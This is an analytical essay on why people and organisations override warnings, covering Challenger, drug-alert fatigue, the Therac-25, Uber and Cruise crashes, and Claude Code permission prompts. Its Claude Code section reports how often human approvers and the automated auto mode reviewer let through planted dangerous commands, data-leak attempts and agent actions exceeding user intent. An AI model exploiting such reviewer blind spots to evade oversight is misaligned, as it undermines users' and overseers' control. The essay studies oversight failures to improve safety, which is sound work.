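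Workers hid 34% of their mistakes. Managers fined a worker who was the only one to report a mistake €0.54 on average, but fined a worker who hid a mistake while a colleague reported one only €0.09. The two workers together paid less when somebody reported a mistake (€0.60) than when nobody did and the ambitious project failed (€0.84). Managers evidently valued the warning, but they still imposed most of the smaller fine on the worker who gave it.

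Overall, reporting a mistake cost a worker €0.18 more in fines than hiding it, far less than the €2 that every team member gained when a warning made the manager switch projects. Fines this small cannot fully explain why workers stayed silent. Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers also wanted to look capable.

The second experiment, with 144 new participants, allowed fines of up to €12 and set the prize at €8 or €40. Workers hid 43% of their mistakes, but the average penalty for reporting, €0.17, was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger prize did not lead to higher fines or more hiding in either experiment, so the main prediction failed when real money was involved. Keeping teams together for ten rounds, which the first experiment also tried, made no difference either.

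The experiments only partly match the payment clerk's situation. Workers who reported a mistake had made it themselves, unlike a clerk who questions somebody else's invoice, so the fines combine blame for the error with any blame for the stoppage. The more relevant result may be that everyone on the team gained from the warning while one person paid most of the fine.

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the next day's launch of Challenger. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the engineers warned that cold weather could freeze the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and cause a disaster. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

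NASA questioned the advice. The Thiokol manager Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that NASA asked the company to reassess its position and supply more data showing that temperature made the problem more serious. He said Thiokol's staff in Utah asked for about five minutes to confer and took around half an hour. They came back saying the temperature data were "inconclusive", and therefore recommended a launch. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, had first sided with his engineers. The Online Ethics Center attributes his reversal to pressure from NASA and from Thiokol's own management.

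The same "inconclusive" data would have led to a halt if Thiokol had needed to show that a cold launch was safe. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the flight record could not show what would happen at lower temperatures. But the engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous, and their doubts were not enough without proof. An organization can reverse the burden of proof in this way without forbidding anyone to object, and anyone who wants to stop because a situation is new will have trouble meeting that burden.

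Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The Presidential Commission called the launch decision flawed. It found that the people who made the decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original written advice against launching or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission considered it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. This suggests that NASA's most senior officials might well have followed the advice, but managers below them had already overridden it.

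In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that the disaster was a mistake made by people who were following their organization's rules. She had begun her research expecting to find misconduct. By her account, the Commission's report had described production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, which suggested that managers knowingly risked lives. She changed her mind after years of studying the records.

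She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. She told Astronomy magazine that concern about the O-rings began in the late 1970s. Engineers kept finding new problems and fixing them, until accepting the failure was "normal and routine for them". NASA's managers had classed the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next exception easier to accept, although a run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still go well about 38% of the time.

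Vaughan's account allows that people felt pressure. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, she looked beyond the launch schedule to two further causes: knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves, and people explained away unwelcome test results. She disputes the idea that managers saw the danger and chose the schedule over the crew. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) calls a decision amoral when self-interest, economics or politics distorts the weighing of costs and benefits so that deliberate wrongdoing or harm results, which she did not find at NASA.

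The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers had knowingly sacrificed safety to keep to the schedule, NASA could have replaced them, punished such decisions and made sure objections reached top officials. If Vaughan is right, their replacements would have inherited the same list of acceptable risks and the same standard of proof, and could have overridden the engineers in good conscience.

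## How false alarms teach people to override

NASA got used to its O-ring problems over a run of safe flights. People who work with an unreliable alarm can learn to discount it in a similar way, even without pressure from a schedule or a manager, because most of the alarms they investigate are false. How fast they learn this probably depends on the precision of halts, which is the share of halts that are correct.

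### Why most halts can be false

Precision follows from the base rate of bad cases, *b*, and two other numbers. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of bad cases that the system halts, and the false-halt rate, *h*, is the share of good cases that it halts. Out of *N* cases, the system correctly halts *N* × *b* × *d* and wrongly halts *N* × (1 − *b*) × *h*. Dividing the correct halts by all the halts removes *N*:

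precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*h*).

In the payment example, *b* is 1%, *d* is 90% and *h* is 5%. Precision is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%, which matches the 90 correct halts out of 585.

Now suppose bad payments become ten times rarer, so the company gets 10 a month instead of 100. The same system halts 9 of them, along with about 500 good payments, and precision drops to 1.8%. The software works as well as before, and the clerks have almost as many halts to clear. But they now have to check about 57 halts to find a correct one, up from six or seven.

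At the original base rate, catching every bad payment would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-halt rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. At the lower base rate, the same cut in false halts would only bring precision back to 15%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that low precision is common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

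A permission prompt that appears before every command of a certain kind is an extreme case. It halts every such command, dangerous or harmless, so *d* and *h* are both 100% and precision equals the base rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, 999 of every thousand prompts are false halts.

A clerk who overrides every halt without reading it is right 85% of the time at the original base rate and 98% of the time at the lower one. But whether a halt is worth investigating also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong payment costs $2,000, investigating a halt saves the company about $308 on average at 15% precision, but only $35 at 1.8%. An hour's investigation might therefore be worth the money at the original base rate but not at the lower one.

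However, the clerk gives up the hour, while the company bears the loss and rarely discovers it. If the company traces 2% of its wrong payments, a clerk who overrides everything at the lower base rate will hear about a mistake once every five or six months, after about 2,800 overrides. Even a diligent clerk could conclude from this that the halts can be ignored.

The conclusion does harm because clerks cannot recognize a correct halt at a glance. The system stops good payments because they resemble bad ones, and both kinds arrive in the same queue with the same message. Clerks have to check each payment to tell them apart, and experience has shown that most of this work is wasted. A clerk who gives up on checking leaves the correct halts unchecked too.

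### Experiments with unreliable alarms

People adjust how often they respond to an alarm based on how reliable it is. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

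A clerk who matched in this way would look into 15% of the payment system's halts. Without a way to tell correct halts from false ones, the clerk would stop about 14 of the 90 bad payments, let the other 76 go, and needlessly hold up 76 good ones. Overriding every halt would lead to fewer mistakes, and respecting every halt would cost far less ($9,900 a month instead of about $154,000). Matching is therefore a poor way to minimize either mistakes or costs, unless people have some other clue about which alarms are true. It also leads people to override a larger share of true alarms as those alarms become rarer.

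Low precision can also slow people down. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people who had repeatedly met false alarms tended to react more slowly to later alarms. A pilot may not have a few seconds to spare, though the same delay would matter little in an accounts department.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

The longest record of how people treat unreliable warnings comes from hospital software that checks drug orders. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, and Poly and colleagues found nearly the same range in 2020. For warnings that two drugs may interact, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction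 Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports 79.8%. The reviews cover different hospitals and alerts, so they can't show whether doctors are becoming more or less attentive.

A newer study found an even higher override rate. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

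Many of those alerts were probably false. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after somebody recorded the allergy, which suggests they could tolerate it. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs.

Doctors overrode 98.9% of the alerts for patients who had taken the drug before and 98.8% for those who had not. If they had used this history to judge the alerts, the first rate should have been far higher than the second. They overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction could be life-threatening. Some patients with no earlier dose on record may have taken the drug elsewhere, so many of these overrides could still have been right. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect an allergy alert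 and pick a meaningless reason to get past it.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether prescribers were right to override drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices connected with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves.

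O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. The range is wide partly because some kinds of alert deserve far more attention than others. In a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include in their review, doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about drugs and kidney function at almost the same rate (77% and 78%). Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Doctors had thus wrongly overridden about 6% of all the allergy alerts and 69% of all the kidney alerts.

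This is consistent with doctors carrying a habit of overriding from mostly false alerts to mostly correct ones. They may also have disagreed with the software about how much kidney function mattered. However, they overrode only 29% of the warnings that a patient was already taking the same drug.

Judgements about whether an override was appropriate are unreliable. Reviewers often accept an override if the doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor", fits the guidelines, so a doctor who picks a reason at random can pass. Reviewers may also fault an override even though the doctor acted on the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may override an alert and then stop another drug or order a heart test in response. In that study's survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the system moderately to very useful, despite a high override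 rate.

Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at what happened to the patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

### Habit from one alert to the next

Doctors may override alerts because they judge each one unimportant, or they may do it out of habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for evidence of habit by following an alert from its first day. A hospital in Singapore introduced the alert in March 2017 to ask doctors whether patients still needed their urinary catheters, which can cause infections if left in too long. None of the 1,152 doctors in the study had seen the alert before.

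Over 20 months, the doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% in less than three seconds and 13.2% in less than one, hardly enough time to read the text. On average, a doctor spent 5.9 seconds on the first alert and 2.4 seconds on the sixtieth. Interns and senior specialists behaved much the same.

The researchers gave each doctor a running habit score, *H*, which changed after every alert:

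*H*(next) = *H* + α(*a* − *H*).

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if the doctor acted on it, and α sets how quickly the score moves. Every doctor's score started at 0. If α is 0.05, one of the three values the researchers tried, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95. Acting on one alert then lowers it only to 0.91, and 14 more dismissals bring it back to 0.95. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, after the researchers adjusted for stable differences between doctors.

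The score rises whether doctors dismiss alerts out of habit or because their decision hasn't changed. The alert came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until somebody answered it, and patients averaged more than 30 alerts each. A doctor who had decided on Monday that a patient needed the catheter might sensibly dismiss the alert all week. No one judged which alerts were correct. The drop in reading time is also ambiguous, because a familiar message takes less time to recognize.

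Doctors' accounts make habit more plausible. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said "you just click through them automatically", and another compared it to whack-a-mole. Some had broken the habit after it led them into an error, but it returned as time passed without another. Several also said they could tell familiar alerts apart by their titles or layout and didn't feel tired of them, so doctors who dismiss an alert quickly are not always doing it without thinking.

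Exposure to alerts also seems to matter over longer periods. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a hospital's doctors for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among those who received more alerts, and more among trainees than among senior staff.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers who use Claude Code also see many permission prompts for harmless commands and a few that matter. They approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, 13 times the rate for prompts. Precision may explain much of the gap, because plans probably need changing far more often than commands need blocking, so reading them is more often worthwhile.

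*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves all the code inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Someone who reads every prompt carefully may therefore still miss the danger.

Many users avoid the prompts by bypassing them or writing standing rules that approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic, nearly half of users had such rules in June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents. Of these, 105 involved a failure of user review, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't be used to estimate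 how often switching the prompts off does harm.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one planted dangerous command, and nothing dangerous would have run if they approved it. Anthropic also had auto mode, the automated reviewer that replaces the prompts, judge these commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

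Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, so human approval added almost nothing in these conditions.

Auto mode did equally well early and late in a session, but the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17% to about 5%. False halts may have worn down their attention. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the prompts in the session can't have caused most of the failure. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, not understood the commands, or not cared because none of their own code was at risk.

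The late group could also have done worse because it contained more people who click quickly. Anthropic does not say whether the planted command's position was random, and quick clickers may have got through more prompts. In that case, the decline would have appeared even if nobody's attention had faded.

The experiment's design favours auto mode in one respect, because it counts only the dangerous commands that got through. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment also doesn't show how developers treat prompts in their own code, where they might be more careful or more hurried. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Still, they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real developers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

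### Automated review as the default

Anthropic responded by taking most of the halts away from the user. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans ran in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Large corporate customers could opt in at first. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

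Anthropic published several error rates for auto mode in its earlier post and its August announcement. The announcement includes tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic changed auto mode in response.

| Test | Errors by auto mode |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
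| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester experiment | Allowed 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks | Allowed 12% before the changes, 7% after |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

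In the same post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August announcement compares auto mode with the typical user's own reviewing, in which nearly everything is approved. Both positions can be true, and which one applies depends on how many users actually read the prompts.

Most of auto mode's blocks would also be false alarms if bad actions were rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand goes too far. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would block 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 good ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct, close to the figure for the payment system. Unlike the payment system, though, auto mode sends most false blocks back to the agent, which tries something else and doesn't get tired of being interrupted. People would see far fewer blocks, though they could still lose patience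 with auto mode and switch it off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, that alone would lower their share of serious cases. A model graded the sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

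The company also had a commercial reason for the change. It reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Because it sells uninterrupted work, it gains from removing prompts whether or not they were protecting anyone. Its error rates could still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

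### Independent studies of approval

Developers' own reports support part of Anthropic's account. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, most of them Claude Code users. Among respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For specific actions, 36% said they did this when an agent asked to reach the internet or connected tools, and 21% when it asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

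Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without a close look (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven types of action.

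Developers who read line-by-line code changes did look more closely at some risky actions. All of this is self-reported, and the researchers discarded well over half of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable. "Often" may also mean different things to different developers.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

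Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals better than growing, well-founded trust does, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers usually have to explain only their rejections, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. The agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure whether the code got better. The approval rate, at 42%, was still far below the 97% for permission prompts.

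A long run of approvals is weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a tool treated those approvals as a preference and asked less often, it could permanently allow actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

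The best evidence against dismissing human approval comes from an experiment with people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review by a model, and the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

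The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, the group with automated review about 54%, and the group that approved each action roughly 60%. The experiment was too small to show whether human approval works better than automated review, but unlike in Anthropic's test, human approval did not do much worse.

Much of the contrast may come from how often the prompts were right. In Yan's experiment, 7 of every 18 prompts (39%) in the group that approved each action were correct halts, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Yan's participants also had less time to form a habit, and their prompts described each action without technical commands.

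Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them approved more of the excessive actions. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," so most decisions came back to them as the day went on. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group.

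## How machines that stop come to be treated as faulty

A clerk who stops reading halt notices affects only the payments in one queue, but a designer who makes a machine harder to stop affects every case it handles afterwards. The designer's change can look like ordinary repair, because a machine that keeps stopping seems broken.

This could happen in five steps. People complain when a machine stops, and somebody logs the complaints. In the log, the stops count as faults. A manager sets a target for reducing them. Engineers raise the threshold so that the machine stops less often. Eventually they weaken or remove its ability to stop. Any of these steps may be sensible, because many of the stops will be mistaken. The sequence does harm when it eliminates correct stops along with the mistaken ones.

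Four machines provide a test: the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, and the driverless cars of Uber, Cruise and Waymo.

| Step | Therac-25 | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes, about slow data entry | No official record | No known link to the design | Yes |
| Stops counted as faults | Yes | Yes, in advance | No official record | Yes |
| Target for fewer stops | No official record | No official record | No official record | No official record |
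| Threshold raised | Partly: one key resumed treatment | Yes: a one-second delay before emergency braking | No official record | Apparently, by a software change |
| Ability to stop weakened or removed | Yes, mostly for other reasons | Yes, partly for other reasons | No official record | No official record |

None of the four is known to have gone through all five steps in order. All four are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies get rid of false halts without hurting anyone.

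### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electron or X-ray beams. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine could shut itself down in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator only had to press the P key, for "proceed", and treatment resumed with the same settings. Operators could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment.

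Pauses were so common that operators learned very little from them. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to these messages. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

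The reason for the P key is less clear. Computing Cases' *System Safety*, a teaching account of the accidents, says the programmers added the retries because the beam was regularly a little out of tune and the software kept suspending treatment. That would fit the fourth step of the sequence well, but it is a secondary account. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed and managed its software, so they had to infer most of it from letters and other documents.

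A complaint that weakened a different check is better documented. Operators set up part of the treatment by hand in the treatment room, then typed the same values at a console outside. The computer compared the two and refused to treat the patient if they differed. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so AECL let them copy the values across by pressing the return key. After that, the computer could be comparing a number with its own copy. According to Leveson and Turner, the change contributed to several of the accidents.

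In four of the six accidents, it is known what the machine did after the overdose. A normal single dose was around 200 rads.

| Accident | What the console showed | Times the operator pressed P | Estimated dose (rads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | No dose | 4 | 13,000–17,000 |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Malfunction 54, with 6 of 202 units delivered | 1 | 16,500–25,000 |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Malfunction 54 | 0 | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 |
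| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | No dose | 1 | 8,000–10,000 |

All four halts were correct, but the console showed an underdose when the patient had received an overdose. The beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring it, which then gave a low reading. An operator who saw "no dose" had good reason to think the patient still needed one. At Tyler in March, the patient felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

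The P key did not cause these accidents, because in each case the machine had delivered the first exposure before it paused. The second Tyler patient died even though the operator never pressed P. Removing the key would have spared some patients a repeat dose. It might also have led someone to investigate sooner, but that is uncertain. At Hamilton the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong and left it in service for six more patients that day.

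The hospital's physicist finally exposed the fault by taking a halt seriously. After the second Tyler overdose, he took the machine out of use and worked with the operator to reproduce Malfunction 54. Leveson and Turner report that he eventually succeeded by editing the prescription very fast, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineers had tested the machine for a day after the first accident without reproducing the malfunction.

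An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but also had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students arrived, and had done so ever since the school acquired it. The staff considered this a recurring electrical nuisance, and nobody knew that the circuits were preventing harm each time. The school's physicist discovered only after the Tyler accidents that the students' odd ways of editing were triggering the software error.

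AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Leveson and Turner think companies were increasingly doing this because they judged hardware safeguards not worth the cost, or trusted software more than hardware. Neither reason involves complaints about stopping, so the Therac-25 reached the last step of the sequence in a different way.

AECL's response to the regulators fits the pattern more closely. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau wrote to the company in November 1985 that a dose-rate malfunction should suspend treatment, so that operators could not simply press P to resume it. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. Four of the six overdoses came after that letter, and the operators in the two Tyler accidents and the 1987 Yakima accident never reached a third retry.

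The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later met similar resistance. In April 1986 AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to edit prescriptions, but the FDA objected that the company's letter implied that "inconvenience to operators outweighs the need to disable the key". In June AECL offered to make all 64 malfunctions suspend treatment, but then proposed keeping the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions. The FDA refused, and AECL gave way in December, 13 months after the Canadian request. Hospitals had not yet installed the changes when the Yakima patient received his overdose in January. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said the changes would have prevented the overdose.

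According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA's Edward Miller concluded that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe. AECL's final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after one pulse that was too strong, whatever the software or the operator did.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's driverless-car unit struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why the car did not brake.

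Uber's system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take very hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g) or a very sudden increase in braking. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

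After that second, the system worked out whether braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, even though braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle |
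| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 44.7 | The system switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It detects a bicycle directly in the car's path; there is no longer room to steer, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; the alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
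| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is the clearest case of engineers treating stops as faults. They did so in advance, when they designed the system, and the NTSB mentions no complaint log or target in its account of the decision.

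The worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and 25 of these were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle ran into the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them, but a car that brakes hard for nothing on a busy road risks being hit. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking when it could only soften a crash, and for having too little else in place to catch a mistake.

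The delay also explains less of the outcome than it seems to. When the system recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 18. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The system lost most of the time in the 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and recognizing the emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

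The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber disabled the Volvo's braking because of these conflicts and not, as far as the record shows, because anyone was tired of the car stopping.

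Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking switched on, in 20 versions that varied how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

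Uber relied mainly on the operator to see danger and brake. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It said that a new tablet had made the second person's job simpler and that smaller crews let it put more cars on the road.

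By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it had reversed nearly all of these decisions. It phased out the one-second delay, let the system brake hard even when that could only reduce the damage, and put two people in each car again. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so the factory braking could stay on. The technical conflict had been solvable, though perhaps not quickly or cheaply.

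Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, which suggests that false alarms were a smaller problem than the company had feared. But the new tests ran on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, and the rest of the software had improved too. Those tests could not show how the original car would have behaved in Arizona without the delay.

### Cruise's pullover after a collision

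On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

The Cruise car stopped correctly, but then moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software chose its response by collision type, and the response to a side impact was to pull over. In a November 2023 recall notice, Cruise said its software could try to pull the car out of traffic when staying in place would have been safer. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

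Human drivers also normally move out of traffic after a minor collision. A car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash, so engineers of driverless cars generally want a car in trouble to move to the least risky position it can reach, which is often the kerb. The rule of pulling over failed here because it depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit and detecting where that person was.

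San Francisco officials complained throughout 2023 about robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets, but no known record ties those complaints to Cruise's rule that its cars should clear the road. Concern about secondary crashes is enough to explain the rule. Cruise is therefore evidence that a machine can be too ready to resume after a stop, but not that complaints made it so.

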